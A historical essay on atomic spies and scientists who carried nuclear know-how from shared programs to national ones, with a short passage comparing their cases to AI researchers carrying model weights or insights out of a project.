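# Scientists Who Carried Weapons Know-How from Shared Programs to National Ones, and What Their Cases Suggest about AI

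## Shared programs, national programs and the kinds of weapons knowledge

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born British physicist, worked on the Manhattan Project, the American-led wartime program that built the first atomic bombs. He passed information about it to the Soviet Union and, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The British Mission*, continued to do so in the late 1940s from inside Britain's own nuclear program. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German consortium that enriches uranium for power stations. He copied centrifuge blueprints there. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) describes how he used them in Pakistan to build the plant that made the fuel for that country's first nuclear bomb.

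Both men took know-how out of a shared program, meaning a weapons or dual-use (civilian and military) project that more than one country staffs or owns. Both gave it to a national program, which a single state runs for its own ends. A "carrier" is anyone who does this, including the many scientists who broke no law. Such cases raise the questions of why these people did it and whether AI researchers who leave a company, or some future international project, could do the same and start a secret rival. The answer to the second question depends largely on what one person can take along, which in turn depends on how the program divides its work and what sort of knowledge the work requires.

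### The Manhattan Project

Britain had an early lead in the theory of the bomb. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists at Birmingham, predicted that a fairly small mass of pure uranium-235 would explode, and by mid-1941 a British government committee had concluded that a bomb was feasible. According to *The British Mission* (Fakley, 1983), a short history by a British defence official, the United States quickly took the lead. When the two countries compared notes in 1943, the estimated cost of the American project had passed $1 billion, while Britain was spending about £500,000 that year. James Chadwick, the senior British technical adviser, decided that Britain should give up the idea of a wartime project at home and send its scientists to America.

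The *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill approved on 19 August, sets out the terms. The two governments promised never to use the weapon against each other, and to use it against others or share information about it with third parties only by mutual consent. Britain left it to the American president to decide a fair division of the postwar commercial benefits. A Combined Policy Committee in Washington, with three American members, two British and one Canadian, would agree on the program of work and allocate scarce materials. Canada did not sign, but according to a letter in the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), Churchill sent the Canadian prime minister a copy the same day and told him that Roosevelt had accepted a Canadian minister, C. D. Howe, on the committee.

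The agreement provided for full exchange of research between people working on the same part of the problem. For the design and running of large plants, the committee would decide case by case what to share. The agreement bound governments and had no rules on vetting staff or on how scientists could use what they remembered after they went home.

The British contingent was small. Fakley counts 19 people, including Fuchs, in the British team at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs. About 35 more joined Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley, which was separating uranium isotopes with electromagnets. Members of the Los Alamos team joined existing groups, and six became heads of joint ones. Most worked on implosion and on bomb assembly, but none joined the groups that prepared plutonium or studied its chemistry and metallurgy, so even trusted insiders learned more about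 some parts of the project than others. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, praised the British contribution but said the United States could have managed without it. Fakley sees no objective way to measure that contribution, though he has no doubt that Britain's later program gained a great deal from the collaboration.

According to the Canadian Encyclopedia's *Canada and the Manhattan Project*, Canada supplied and processed uranium, researched how to produce and extract plutonium, and provided scientists and facilities. This work centred on the Montreal Laboratory, a joint British and Canadian establishment whose research began moving to Chalk River, Ontario, in 1944. Howe had hesitated over the expense, but Voices of the Manhattan Project, an oral-history collection, reports that he approved the laboratory in August 1942 partly because he expected atomic energy to matter after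 the war and wanted Canadian scientists to train in it.

### Urenco

Urenco was a commercial venture meant to make nuclear fuel. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each been developing the gas centrifuge, and on 4 March 1970 they signed the Treaty of Almelo. The treaty, which the UK government published as *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), obliges the three states to exploit the centrifuge commercially only through joint enterprises, and forbids them to let the resulting information or equipment help any state without nuclear weapons to acquire them.

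The three governments supervised the collaboration through a Joint Committee of one representative per state. It decided unanimously and had to approve any transfer of information outside the three countries. Under it were two companies. Urenco Ltd sold the enrichment work and Centec coordinated research, according to a history by Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch nuclear documentation centre, written for a project with anti-nuclear campaign groups. National partners owned both companies in equal thirds. Urenco Ltd's partners were British Nuclear Fuels, the German firm Uranit and Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland (UCN). The plants remained more or less national, with a common sales office, until a reorganisation in 1993. Urenco's annual report for 2022 still lists ownership in thirds, with one held by the British government, one by the Dutch government and one by two German utilities.

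Khan worked one level further down, at FDO, an Amsterdam company that belonged to the VMF/Stork group, according to Kernenergie in Nederland's *Urenco/UCN Almelo*. The WISE Uranium Project's ownership diagram, *URENCO Company Links*, also includes the group among UCN's small minority shareholders. In a speech to Parliament (Hansard, 1979), the British energy minister Norman Lamont described FDO simply as a subcontractor to UCN.

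Security followed the same national lines. The treaty set common minimum standards, but each state named its own agency to carry them out, cleared its own people for access to the others' sites, and kept the sole right to investigate and prosecute a leak on its territory. Lamont told Parliament that a citizen of any fourth country needed the Joint Committee's express agreement to see confidential material, and that nobody had asked for it in Khan's case. Applying the rule depended on a Dutch subcontractor and the Dutch authorities, and Britain and West Germany had no direct way of noticing the omission.

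### Why a design is not enough

A nuclear explosion is a very fast chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, releasing energy and more neutrons, which split more nuclei. The material that can sustain this reaction in a bomb is called fissile material, in practice highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of the same element that differ slightly in weight, and only a small part of it is the useful isotope, uranium-235. A state must therefore either enrich uranium, which means increasing its proportion of uranium-235, or make plutonium in a reactor. Wood and colleagues call producing fissile material the most difficult step in building a weapon, and a government cannot build a bomb without it, even with perfect designs.

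Enrichment is difficult because the isotopes are chemically identical and can be separated only by their difference in weight. A gas centrifuge is a cylinder that spins a gaseous uranium compound at very high speed. The heavier molecules concentrate towards the wall, and the machine draws off one stream slightly richer in uranium-235 and another slightly poorer. Because one centrifuge achieves little, operators connect many into a cascade, in which each stage further enriches gas from the stage before.

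Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so states have a lawful reason to own them. A centrifuge plant also uses little electricity and can look like any other industrial building. Wood and colleagues conclude that inspectors have little chance of finding a hidden one unless they already know where to look. Khan's blueprints therefore concerned both the hardest step and the technology best suited to concealment.

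Los Alamos worked on the other part of the problem, how to bring the material together. A chain reaction dies out in fissile material that is too small or too spread out, so a bomb has to pack enough of it together almost instantly. A gun-type bomb fires one piece of enriched uranium into another. An implosion bomb surrounds a plutonium core with explosives that compress it from all sides. Plutonium needs implosion because some of its atoms split spontaneously, which would start the reaction too early in the slower gun design and make it fizzle.

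The two designs differed greatly in how much knowledge they required. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, writes that the Los Alamos scientists remained unsure whether implosion would work, which was one reason for the Trinity test of July 1945. The United States used its uranium bomb untested, though Dennis attributes this to a shortage of uranium for a second one. Most of the British at Los Alamos worked on implosion, the design whose secrets were more useful to a newcomer.

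### Explicit and tacit knowledge

Drawings and reports are explicit knowledge. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, takes her definitions from the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They call knowledge explicit if people can put it into words or symbols, and so store it, copy it and pass it on by impersonal means. Tacit knowledge has not been put into words or symbols, and perhaps cannot be. The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a chemist who had emigrated to Britain. He observed that "we can know more than we can tell". Polanyi had a political purpose. He argued that if the skill of research resides in the researchers, the state can never possess it and should not try to plan science.

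Dennis gives an example from the 1930s. Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers on the cyclotron, its machine for accelerating particles, but builders elsewhere often failed until they had one of Lawrence's students on hand. Merle Tuve, one of the best experimental physicists of the decade, hired a Berkeley graduate to be safe.

Iran received its first centrifuge blueprints and components in 1987, from a source that investigators later identified as Khan and his suppliers. Many of the centrifuges that Iranian technicians assembled destroyed themselves. Gholamreza Aghazadeh, head of the country's atomic energy organisation, explained why in a television interview in April 2006, available in English in MEMRI's *Iranian Nuclear Energy Organization Head Reveals Details About Iran's Nuclear Project*. He said the technicians had worked with bare hands, and no book had warned them to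 wear cloth gloves. A trace of sweat on the rotor was enough to unbalance it, and the spinning machine turned to powder.

Carrigan reckons that Iran lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks learning this lesson. Aghazadeh had an obvious interest in showing that Iranian engineers solved their problems unaided, so the story may be neater than what happened. It also illustrates only the mild form of tacit knowledge, since anyone who had worked on an assembly line that used gloves could have said "wear gloves" on the first day. A weapons designer's judgement takes much longer to develop. Dennis reports that the American laboratories need roughly ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a creative weapons designer. MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of tacit knowledge includes both what nobody happened to write down and what nobody could write down.

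The border between tacit and explicit knowledge also shifts over time. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. At first, each laboratory relied on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine that does it. A carrier's personal skill may be valuable in a technology's first years and much less so once manufacturers have built that skill into equipment.

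### Three routes out

Know-how has left shared programs by three main routes. First, a scientist may spy while still working in the program, passing on papers or answering questions. The receiving country gets explicit knowledge, often while it is still fresh, but not the scientist's hands-on skill. Second, a scientist may leave with documents, bringing both the papers and the ability to interpret them. Third, a scientist may return home openly with only memory and skill, often with the former hosts fully aware.

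The open return attracts the least attention and may well be the most important route. Carrigan finds that nearly every state with a successful nuclear program sent scientists abroad for training in the early years and then brought them back, and that these states almost never recruited foreigners for significant work. Her finding extends beyond shared programs, since much of the training took place in other countries' national laboratories. Fuchs used two routes, passing knowledge to the Soviet Union as a spy and bringing it to Britain in person when he returned from Los Alamos to work there as a scientist.

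Khan is harder to place. *The Khan Affair*, a summary of a file in the British national archives, records that his employer let him take secret documents home to translate with his wife's help. He also asked staff to photograph centrifuge drawings, which looks like spying in post. After moving to Pakistan, he wrote to former contacts for more. Nothing in the file suggests that he took the job in 1972 to steal anything, and at the time he denied having passed on the translated documents. "Leaving with documents" is the nearest fit, because Pakistan obtained the designs and Khan together, but he began collecting while still employed and kept making requests after he left.

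### What an AI researcher could carry

The ingredients of AI are compute, model weights and algorithmic insights. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train models and run experiments. Analysts often count it in H100 equivalents, which are multiples of one widely used Nvidia chip. Model weights are the file of numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model. An algorithmic insight is an idea about how to build or train models that gets better results from the same compute. Someone can carry away an insight in their head or weights on a drive, but compute is physical plant and stays where it is. In that respect compute loosely resembles fissile material, but a thief who copies a bomb design still has to make the material, whereas a thief who copies the weights gets a trained model without needing the compute to train it.

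As of December 2026, companies build frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day, and no group of states runs a joint project to do so. Nobody has yet left an international AI project to start a national one, so any claim about such a person has to be inferred from the nuclear cases and from what happens when researchers leave companies.

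## What archives and confessions show about the Manhattan Project spies

The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project mostly from people who kept their posts and handed over papers. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, estimates that about 200,000 people took part in the American, British and Canadian efforts. Only a few hundred of them knew enough to give away much that mattered. The known spies made up less than 0.1% of the workforce, but the historians John Earl Haynes, Harvey Klehr and Alexander Vassiliev estimate that the spies passed about 10,000 pages of material, enough to cover the design of machinery and plants as well as general principles.

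The evidence about these spies comes from their own confessions and testimony, from Soviet cables that American codebreakers partly read, and from notes that Vassiliev, a former KGB officer, took in the agency's archive. These accounts disagree in places, most visibly in Fuchs's case, which is also the best documented.

### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was born in 1911, the son of a Lutheran pastor who became a Quaker and an outspoken socialist. As a student he joined the Social Democrats, then left them for the Communists because he thought the Social Democrats had failed to resist Hitler. He went into hiding after the Reichstag fire of 1933 and reached Britain later that year. He took a doctorate at Bristol. Physics Today's *Klaus Fuchs* (2016) recounts that he then worked under the physicist Max Born in Edinburgh. In 1940 the British government interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada.

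After Fuchs's release, Rudolf Peierls, whose calculation with Otto Frisch had started the British project, recruited him for bomb research in Birmingham, where he lodged with the Peierls family. *‘What did you do to them Klaus?’* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023), a study based on security service files, found that Fuchs got his clearance despite the misgivings of MI5, the British security service, because Peierls vouched for him. In 1942, the year Fuchs became a British subject and swore allegiance to the king, he volunteered his services to the Soviet Union. According to a summary of his MI5 file at the National Archives, his handlers over the next seven years came from both the KGB (as it was later called) and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence.

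The Birmingham work concerned gaseous diffusion, a way of enriching uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. Fuchs met a contact every two or three months. At first he handed over only papers he had written himself, but he soon began to pass on whatever he knew.

In December 1943 Fuchs moved to New York to help design K-25, the diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. His task was to calculate how fluctuations in the gas flow would affect the plant's output. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy printed letters from two Americans who had worked with him. Manson Benedict, of the company that designed the plant, explained that Fuchs had to know the number and size of the stages, their temperatures and pressures, and the intended output to do these calculations. Karl Cohen, who had run the theoretical division of the Columbia University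 laboratory, believed that Fuchs also knew how to make the barriers. Benedict was less sure. Fuchs's contact with the work ended long before the plant ran, he never had its detailed specifications, and he may not have known which type of barrier the builders finally chose.

Both men were writing from memory seven years later, and both were angry. But Cohen also pointed out that the variables of a diffusion plant are so closely connected that fixing a few of them determines the rest within narrow limits. Explicit knowledge is more useful when the person carrying it understands it, and a theorist of Fuchs's ability could have used these connections to reconstruct the American program from scattered pieces of information, whatever he saw in any one meeting.

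In New York the Soviets gave Fuchs a courier, an American chemist named Harry Gold. Gold later told the FBI that Fuchs had given him information five times: twice in New York in 1944, once in Cambridge, Massachusetts, early in 1945, and twice in Santa Fe later that year. From August 1944 Fuchs worked at Los Alamos, in the theoretical division under Hans Bethe. After Fuchs was arrested, Bethe told a newspaper that he "knew everything we did".

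Fuchs passed on the principle of the plutonium bomb from Los Alamos. In the 1950 statement excerpted in The National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*, he called this "the worst I have done". In a cable of 10 April 1945, Moscow praised his latest report, which covered the implosion method and the electromagnetic separation of uranium, and then asked follow-up questions. Unlike a stolen document, an agent in post can answer such questions.

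Fuchs also attended a secret conference in April 1946 on the "Super", an early concept for the hydrogen bomb. Hirsch and Mathews (1990), in *The H-Bomb*, used a declassified history that Bethe wrote in 1952 to show that American calculations in 1950 overturned nearly every assumption behind that design. Bethe concluded that Soviet scientists who relied on Fuchs's information would have run into the same failure. But he had no access to Soviet files, and some later researchers rate Fuchs's contribution to the Soviet hydrogen bomb more highly.

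In mid-1946 Fuchs returned to Britain, where he became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, the new atomic research laboratory. From 1947 he met a Soviet contact in London about every two months and reported on British work too. In November 1947 he was part of the British delegation to a Washington conference about which wartime secrets the three allies should keep. By his own account he began to hold material back during these years, and he last handed over information in February or March 1949.

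American codebreakers, in a program later known as Venona, exposed Fuchs by deciphering wartime cables about a source called REST and later CHARLES. One cable referred to MSN-12, a report Fuchs had written for a series by the British scientists in New York. Another mentioned a sister in America and a trip to Chicago, which fitted Fuchs but not Peierls, the other main suspect. The FBI and British intelligence had identified Fuchs by August 1949, according to a memorandum by the codebreakers' employer at the time, the Armed Forces Security Agency (AFSA, 1950).

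The British could not use the cables in court without revealing that the Americans were reading them, so they needed a confession. Fuchs had told Harwell's security officer that his father was moving to the Soviet zone of Germany, and William Skardon of MI5 used this as a reason to start interviewing him. When Skardon accused him of passing information to the Soviets, Fuchs replied that he did not think so, and he kept to that answer for weeks. On 24 January 1950 he told Skardon his life story again and said that nothing would persuade him to talk, but after lunch he began to answer questions. Three days later he dictated and signed a statement. He gave the technical details separately to Michael Perrin, a scientist in the British atomic program.

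The trial on 1 March lasted less than 90 minutes. Fuchs pleaded guilty and received 14 years, the maximum. The conviction rested entirely on his confession. He served nine years and then moved to East Germany, where he became deputy director of a nuclear research institute.

### Theodore Hall, Allan Nunn May and David Greenglass

Theodore Hall came to Los Alamos from Harvard in January 1944, at 18, as the project's youngest physicist. Later that year he offered his help to a Soviet representative in New York. According to Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel's book *Bombshell* (1997), as summarised in the Associated Press report *Suspected Spy Tells Story After 50 Years* in the Spokesman-Review, Hall then wrote out a description of the implosion principle and gave it to Saville Sax, his former Harvard roommate, who took it to a Soviet officer in New York. If the book is right, Moscow learned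 of implosion from Hall before it did from Fuchs. With two sources, Soviet scientists could also check one version against the other in case the FBI had planted false information.

Allan Nunn May, a British physicist, worked at the Montreal Laboratory and made three visits in 1944 to the Chicago laboratory that developed reactors. He had no access to bomb design. In 1945 he gave a Soviet officer a written report on atomic research and tiny samples of uranium-235 and uranium-233, which another officer flew to Moscow. Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected that autumn with papers that led investigators to Nunn May. In May 1946 a London court sentenced him to ten years in prison.

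It is uncertain how much May gave away. He said his report was mostly material that the authorities had since published or were about to publish. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy called this a lie because he had access to far more, and thought it prudent to assume that he had told the Soviets nearly everything important. That assumption is reasonable for a damage assessment, but it is not evidence of what he wrote.

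David Greenglass was an army machinist at Los Alamos who made moulds for the explosive lenses, the shaped charges that squeeze the plutonium core. He gave Gold sketches and written descriptions, and later a diagram of the whole bomb. When a Soviet officer asked him for a mathematical formula for the lenses, he could not supply one. Gold once proposed visiting him again, but the Soviet officer in charge thought it not worth the trouble. The committee ranked Greenglass last among the atomic spies, though it allowed that he might have passed on mould-making know-how that Fuchs, a theorist, lacked.

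Bruno Pontecorvo, an Italian-born reactor physicist who had worked in Canada and then at Harwell, defected to the Soviet Union in September 1950, disappearing with his family through Finland. The committee had no proof that he had ever spied, but it ranked him second only to Fuchs because Soviet scientists now had access to both him and everything he remembered. Of these cases, his is the closest to that of a scientist who changes programs, and it shows how little prior espionage matters once someone has moved.

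### What they said about their motives

Fuchs said in his statement that he had trusted Soviet policy completely and had believed that the Western allies were letting Germany and Russia fight each other to death. His father had taught him to follow his conscience, but as a young communist in Germany he had come to think that party discipline ranked above private ideas of decency. He kept friendship and secret work in separate compartments of his mind so that he could live among colleagues he liked while deceiving them, and he called this "controlled schizophrenia". After the war he came to disapprove of much that the Soviet Union did, and he said these doubts made him stop spying.

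Fuchs explained his motives at such length that Skardon had trouble getting him to talk about what he had done, although History Today's *Catching Fuchs*, a review by the former diplomat Rodric Braithwaite, holds that he never explained them. Part of his explanation is inconsistent. He told Skardon that he took his oath of allegiance seriously but claimed the right to follow his conscience if conditions in Britain came to resemble those in Germany in 1932. They had not when he swore the oath, and by then he was already spying or about to start.

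Hall gave his reasons twice, some fifty years apart, and both times his main concern was the balance of power. Vassiliev copied the earlier version from the KGB's record of Hall's first approach in 1944. In it, Hall argued that only the Soviet Union could be trusted with such a weapon, but since nobody could take it away from the other powers, Moscow should "stay abreast of the progress of experiments and construction" so that no one could blackmail it at a peace conference. In the 1990s he wrote that he had worried about an American monopoly if a depression followed the war, and that an unbroken monopoly might have led to atomic war, perhaps against China.

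The accounts differ on what Hall set out to do. In later life he maintained that he had originally meant only to tell the Soviets that the bomb project existed, and Fuchs made the same claim about his own intentions. Both men may have slid from a warning into regular supply, but this is also the least damaging way to describe how they began. In Hall's case, the evidence suggests that he was playing down his original intentions. Besides the remark about keeping abreast of the work, a Soviet cable of 12 November 1944 records that he had already handed over a report on Los Alamos and named the leading staff.

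May called the affair extremely painful and described it as a contribution he could make to the safety of mankind. His lawyer compared scientists to doctors, who consider themselves bound to share a discovery that benefits everyone. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at 16, but he did not volunteer to spy. His wife, Ruth, brought him the proposal on behalf of his sister Ethel and her husband, Julius Rosenberg. She also told him he was working on an atomic bomb, which he had not known.

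Fuchs also had help from his sister Kristel, who lived in Massachusetts and helped him and Gold find each other when they lost touch. Family ties made it easier to start spying and probably harder to stop, since a confession could send a relative to prison. Greenglass still testified against the Rosenbergs, who both died in the electric chair.

The spies received little money. May took $500. Greenglass took $850, and then $5,000 to flee the country when arrests began. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy explained small payments as a standard Soviet technique for compromising agents and making blackmail possible. Fuchs accepted £100 after his return to Britain. He told Skardon that the sum was a symbol of his subservience to the cause, and KGB files contain a similar explanation, that he took it to prove his loyalty. Because the British and Soviet records agree, this is one of the more reliable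 facts about his state of mind.

The committee's staff also offered psychological explanations, blaming arrogance, a lack of liberal-arts education and a wish to make society as orderly as a laboratory. These theories explain very little, because thousands of physicists had the same training and did not spy. The staff's observation that Soviet officers looked for people with access is more convincing, and it is enough to account for the number of physicists among the spies.

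### How far the records can be trusted

Fuchs gave the British and the KGB different accounts of his change of heart. In 1950 he told the British that he had recovered his conscience and rejected subordinating it to the party. About a decade later, after his release, he met KGB officers in a Moscow restaurant and told them that bourgeois ideology had influenced him too much and that he had since corrected himself. He had reasons to please both audiences. Skardon had let him believe that he might keep his job at Harwell if he confessed, and by the time of the Moscow meeting he was living in a communist state. Both versions include a period of doubt, and he did break off contact in early 1949. Fear of discovery may have contributed, although investigators did not identify him until that summer.

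Fuchs also left things out of his confession on purpose. He wrote that he would do nothing to give away the intermediaries who had trusted him. When FBI agents visited him in prison that spring, he failed to recognise photographs of Gold and identified him only from moving film, after Gold had confessed. American officials worried, however, that Fuchs might have confessed to too much. If he claimed to have passed secrets that he had never passed on, and the government published the confession, Moscow would learn them from the newspapers.

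The Venona cables avoid these problems because their writers never expected Western officials to read them. But the codebreakers recovered only parts of many messages, the people in them have cover names, and an officer reporting to Moscow had good reason to make his sources sound important. Mistakes in matching cover names to people have lasted for decades. In 1999 an article in *The Spectator* mistook Peierls for an agent code-named first FOGEL and then PERS. Vassiliev's notes later showed that the agent was Russell McNutt, an American engineer who had worked on K-25's cooling system.

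Vassiliev made those notes in the 1990s, when an official project briefly opened KGB files to selected researchers. He copied and summarised documents by hand in notebooks, which he later had sent to him in Britain. He, Haynes and Klehr based their book *Spies* (2009) on these notebooks. They are the fullest source on the Soviet side, but outsiders cannot check them against the originals. Because they come from KGB files, they are a poorer guide to the work Fuchs did for the GRU. Hall's wartime statement has passed through a Soviet officer's report, Vassiliev's copy and an English translation, so the cable of November 1944 matters because it reached the West by a separate route.

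The cables also show how badly court records undercount spies. Anyone relying on convictions alone would have missed Hall, one of the two most important atomic spies, for more than forty years. In August 1950 AFSA reported that the FBI had identified and arrested all the major figures in the atomic ring. Hall was still free, although the November 1944 cable gave his real name, age and university. According to The Nation's *One Brother Gave the Soviets the A-Bomb. The Other Got a Medal*, the FBI had been pursuing him since April. Unlike Fuchs, he admitted nothing under questioning, and the government would not reveal the cables to convict him. He moved to England, worked in biophysics at Cambridge and was never charged. The public learned his name only when the government released the Venona decrypts in the mid-1990s.

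### Why security failed

The historian Alex Wellerstein argues that General Groves's security system was meant to keep the project secret from the Axis, from wartime allies such as the Soviet Union, and from American politicians and the public. It worked well against the Axis and Congress, which Groves feared would cut off funding or investigate him afterwards. After the war, he told Congress that his officers had concentrated on preventing leaks and indiscretions, not on finding disloyal staff. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy took a more sympathetic view. Because the project's existence was secret, its guards had to watch everyone and could not concentrate on the few hundred people who could help the Soviet Union most.

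Responsibility for security was also divided. The army vetted the project's staff itself, and the FBI, which was on hostile terms with army intelligence, had no part in the vetting until 1947. The need for secrecy could also protect a suspect. Clarence Hiskey, a chemist on the project, came under suspicion during the war. The historian Harvey Klehr told Pruitt, a writer for History.com, that the authorities did not want Hiskey arrested because a charge would have exposed the work.

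The Quebec Agreement had no vetting rules, so the Americans relied on British assurances about the British scientists. Groves told a senator in 1946 that checking a British clearance was neither practicable nor customary. The British had known since 1941 that Gestapo reports named Fuchs as a communist, but they could not verify the charge. Prime Minister Clement Attlee told Parliament in March 1950 that the Gestapo had accused everybody of communism and that proper inquiries had found nothing against Fuchs. A month later the Lord Chancellor had to correct his own earlier statement and acknowledged that Fuchs's name had appeared in a notebook belonging to a suspect in the Canadian spy case, which Canada had promptly given to Britain. The name was one in a long list, and he maintained that nobody could have seen its significance then.

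MI5 once came close to catching Fuchs. In late 1946 Harwell's security officer, Henry Arnold, raised concerns about him. MI5 watched Fuchs for several months from January 1947 and found nothing, which Kassimeris and Price attribute to a pause in his contacts. Fuchs himself dated his first London meeting to the beginning of 1947, so the surveillance may have narrowly missed it. Fuchs was also careful, and Arnold later testified that he had once thought him exceptionally security-conscious.

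Limits on access worked better than attempts to judge loyalty. Groves did not suspect May, but in the spring of 1945 he refused him a fourth visit to Chicago because May had already seen more there than any other British physicist. Fuchs faced no such limit. The British let their theorists work on every part of the problem, and Cohen thought that by the end of 1943 Fuchs understood the whole project as well as its most senior American members did.

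The project also needed talent more than political reliability. Kassimeris and Price note that many British scientists with communist sympathies received wartime clearances that officials would have refused in peacetime. The Americans took a similar risk in letting Robert Oppenheimer run Los Alamos despite his many left-wing connections, a gamble that History Today says succeeded. The committee reported that American scientists almost unanimously believed the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues. A rule strict enough to exclude Fuchs on the evidence available in 1941 would also have excluded many loyal refugees.

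### The diplomatic damage

By most estimates, the spying saved the Soviet program a year or more, and it damaged trust between the former allies. May was exposed in early 1946, as governments were beginning to discuss placing atomic energy under international control. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who have studied those negotiations, suggest that the affair may have reduced the chance that states would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body. They are right to be cautious, because the talks faced many other obstacles. But there was suspicion during the talks. In 1947 the *New York Times* reported that Bernard Baruch, the chief American negotiator, had told Congress that Soviet delegates asked questions which only inside information could explain.

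Historians disagree about how much Fuchs damaged relations between Britain and the United States. Kassimeris and Price call the effect hugely detrimental. The Foreign Office's historians, in *What's the Context?* (2020), conclude that the case neither seriously disrupted the relationship nor changed the basis of atomic cooperation, although the three wartime partners suspended their talks when police arrested him. These judgements are closer than they look, because the United States had already stopped most sharing after the war and little cooperation was left to damage. But in February 1950 Britain lost a chance to restore it. American defence officials had favoured a plan under which Britain would send plutonium to the United States to be made into weapons.

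Fuchs's arrest strengthened the argument in Washington for a larger arsenal. On 31 January 1950, President Truman ordered continued work on the hydrogen bomb. According to the White House, he did not yet know about Fuchs. Hirsch and Mathews find that the case did influence his order six weeks later for an all-out program. Britain tried to reassure the United States with positive vetting, a more intrusive check on people in atomic work.

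Fuchs's arrest also harmed innocent colleagues. On the day it became public, MI5 applied for warrants to intercept the communications of several atomic scientists, including Peierls. His wife, Genia, wrote to Fuchs in custody that their own friends, as well as officials, would now suspect scientists. MI5 eventually concluded that there was no substantial doubt about Peierls's loyalty. In 1957 the American authorities nevertheless told Britain not to show him any classified American information, and he gave up his consultancy at Harwell.

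## Scientists who took weapons knowledge home openly

Fuchs's colleagues on the British team at Los Alamos saw many of the same secrets he did. One of them, the mathematician William Penney, used what he had learned to lead the work on a British bomb, which was legal. French scientists went home from the wartime laboratory in Montreal with the quiet help of its British director. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, left Soviet captivity knowing how to build an advanced centrifuge. The scientists' former hosts usually knew where they were going, and sometimes forced them to leave.

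### Britain after Los Alamos

Penney was an expert on blast waves. Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, a short history published by the laboratory, credits him with calculating the height at which the bombs should explode over Japan. Lee (2022), in *Crucial?*, a study of the British contribution, says he was one of five people who advised on the direction of the whole program and the only Briton on the committee that drew up the list of targets. He therefore had a broader view of the project than most specialists, which someone starting a new program would need.

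In August 1946 the US Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which barred the transfer of restricted information to other countries, including how to produce fissile material. The British scientists still working at Los Alamos lost access to documents they had used freely until then, including, Piccolo notes, their own reports. The last of them, Ernest Titterton, left on 12 April 1947. From then on, Britain depended more heavily on what its scientists remembered and could work out again.

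Many historians have treated the Act as a sudden break. Lee is more sympathetic to recent research that says it put an existing policy into law, since American officials had been trying to limit what they told the British from early 1943. Either way, the Act hardened British resolve. Just before it passed, Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the American ambassador that Britain would build its own plants if it became law. In October 1946 Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, argued for a British bomb, partly because the American secretary of state had just talked down to him and he did not want any successor to be treated the same way. The government formally decided to go ahead in January 1947. It also hoped that a working program would persuade the Americans to cooperate again.

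Lee points out that the returning scientists had only fragmentary knowledge because the Manhattan Project had kept its teams apart. Britain still had to make components to unusual precision and produce its own fissile material. Fuchs helped with the theory from Harwell while reporting to Moscow. Britain tested its first bomb in 1952, more than five years after deciding to build one.

Fakley thinks the postwar program would have taken a very different course without the wartime collaboration. He was a defence official and had Penney edit the text, so his judgement is an insider's. When the two countries resumed exchanges in 1958, they found that their weapons had developed in remarkably similar ways during eleven years of separate work. Shared training at Los Alamos may explain this, but the physics may also leave competent designers few alternatives, in which case the similarity is little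 evidence of what the scientists carried. Some of the knowledge came from Britain originally, since Frisch and Peierls had done their calculation in Birmingham three years before the mission left.

### The French scientists of the Montreal Laboratory

France was not a party to the Quebec Agreement, but a few of its scientists worked inside the project. Before the war, the physicist Frédéric Joliot had led a group in Paris that was one of the world's best on nuclear chain reactions. When France fell in June 1940, Joliot stayed, while his collaborators Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski escaped to Britain with 26 cans of Norwegian heavy water. Heavy water slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, which allows a reactor to run on natural uranium. The two men worked at Cambridge and then at the Montreal Laboratory, which the chemists Jules Guéron and Bertrand Goldschmidt and the physicist Pierre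 Auger also joined. Delime (2022) reconstructs their story in the doctoral thesis *Les chercheurs français dans les projets Manhattan et Tube Alloys 1939-1945*, using official archives, interviews and private papers, including Halban's diaries.

General Groves worried more about the French scientists than about the British. According to *Guéron, Jules*, from the Historical Archives of the European Union, Guéron was one of those who, on their own initiative, told Charles de Gaulle about the coming weapon during de Gaulle's visit to Ottawa in July 1944. Later that year John Anderson, the British minister in charge, let Halban visit Joliot in liberated Paris. Groves complained to his superiors of "an uncontrolled flow of information to the French".

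A memorandum of January 1945 listed what the French probably knew, including the Canadian heavy-water reactor and some details of the American reactors at Chicago and at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium. Groves considered sending Halban, Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt home with a reminder of their secrecy pledges, but he expected most of them, as loyal public servants, to do what the French government asked. If Joliot refused an Allied offer of postwar talks, Groves recommended confining the four men in Canada and forbidding them to communicate with anyone. British officials doubted that this was legal. The Combined Policy Committee decided to promise talks and remove Halban from the laboratory, and the other three kept working.

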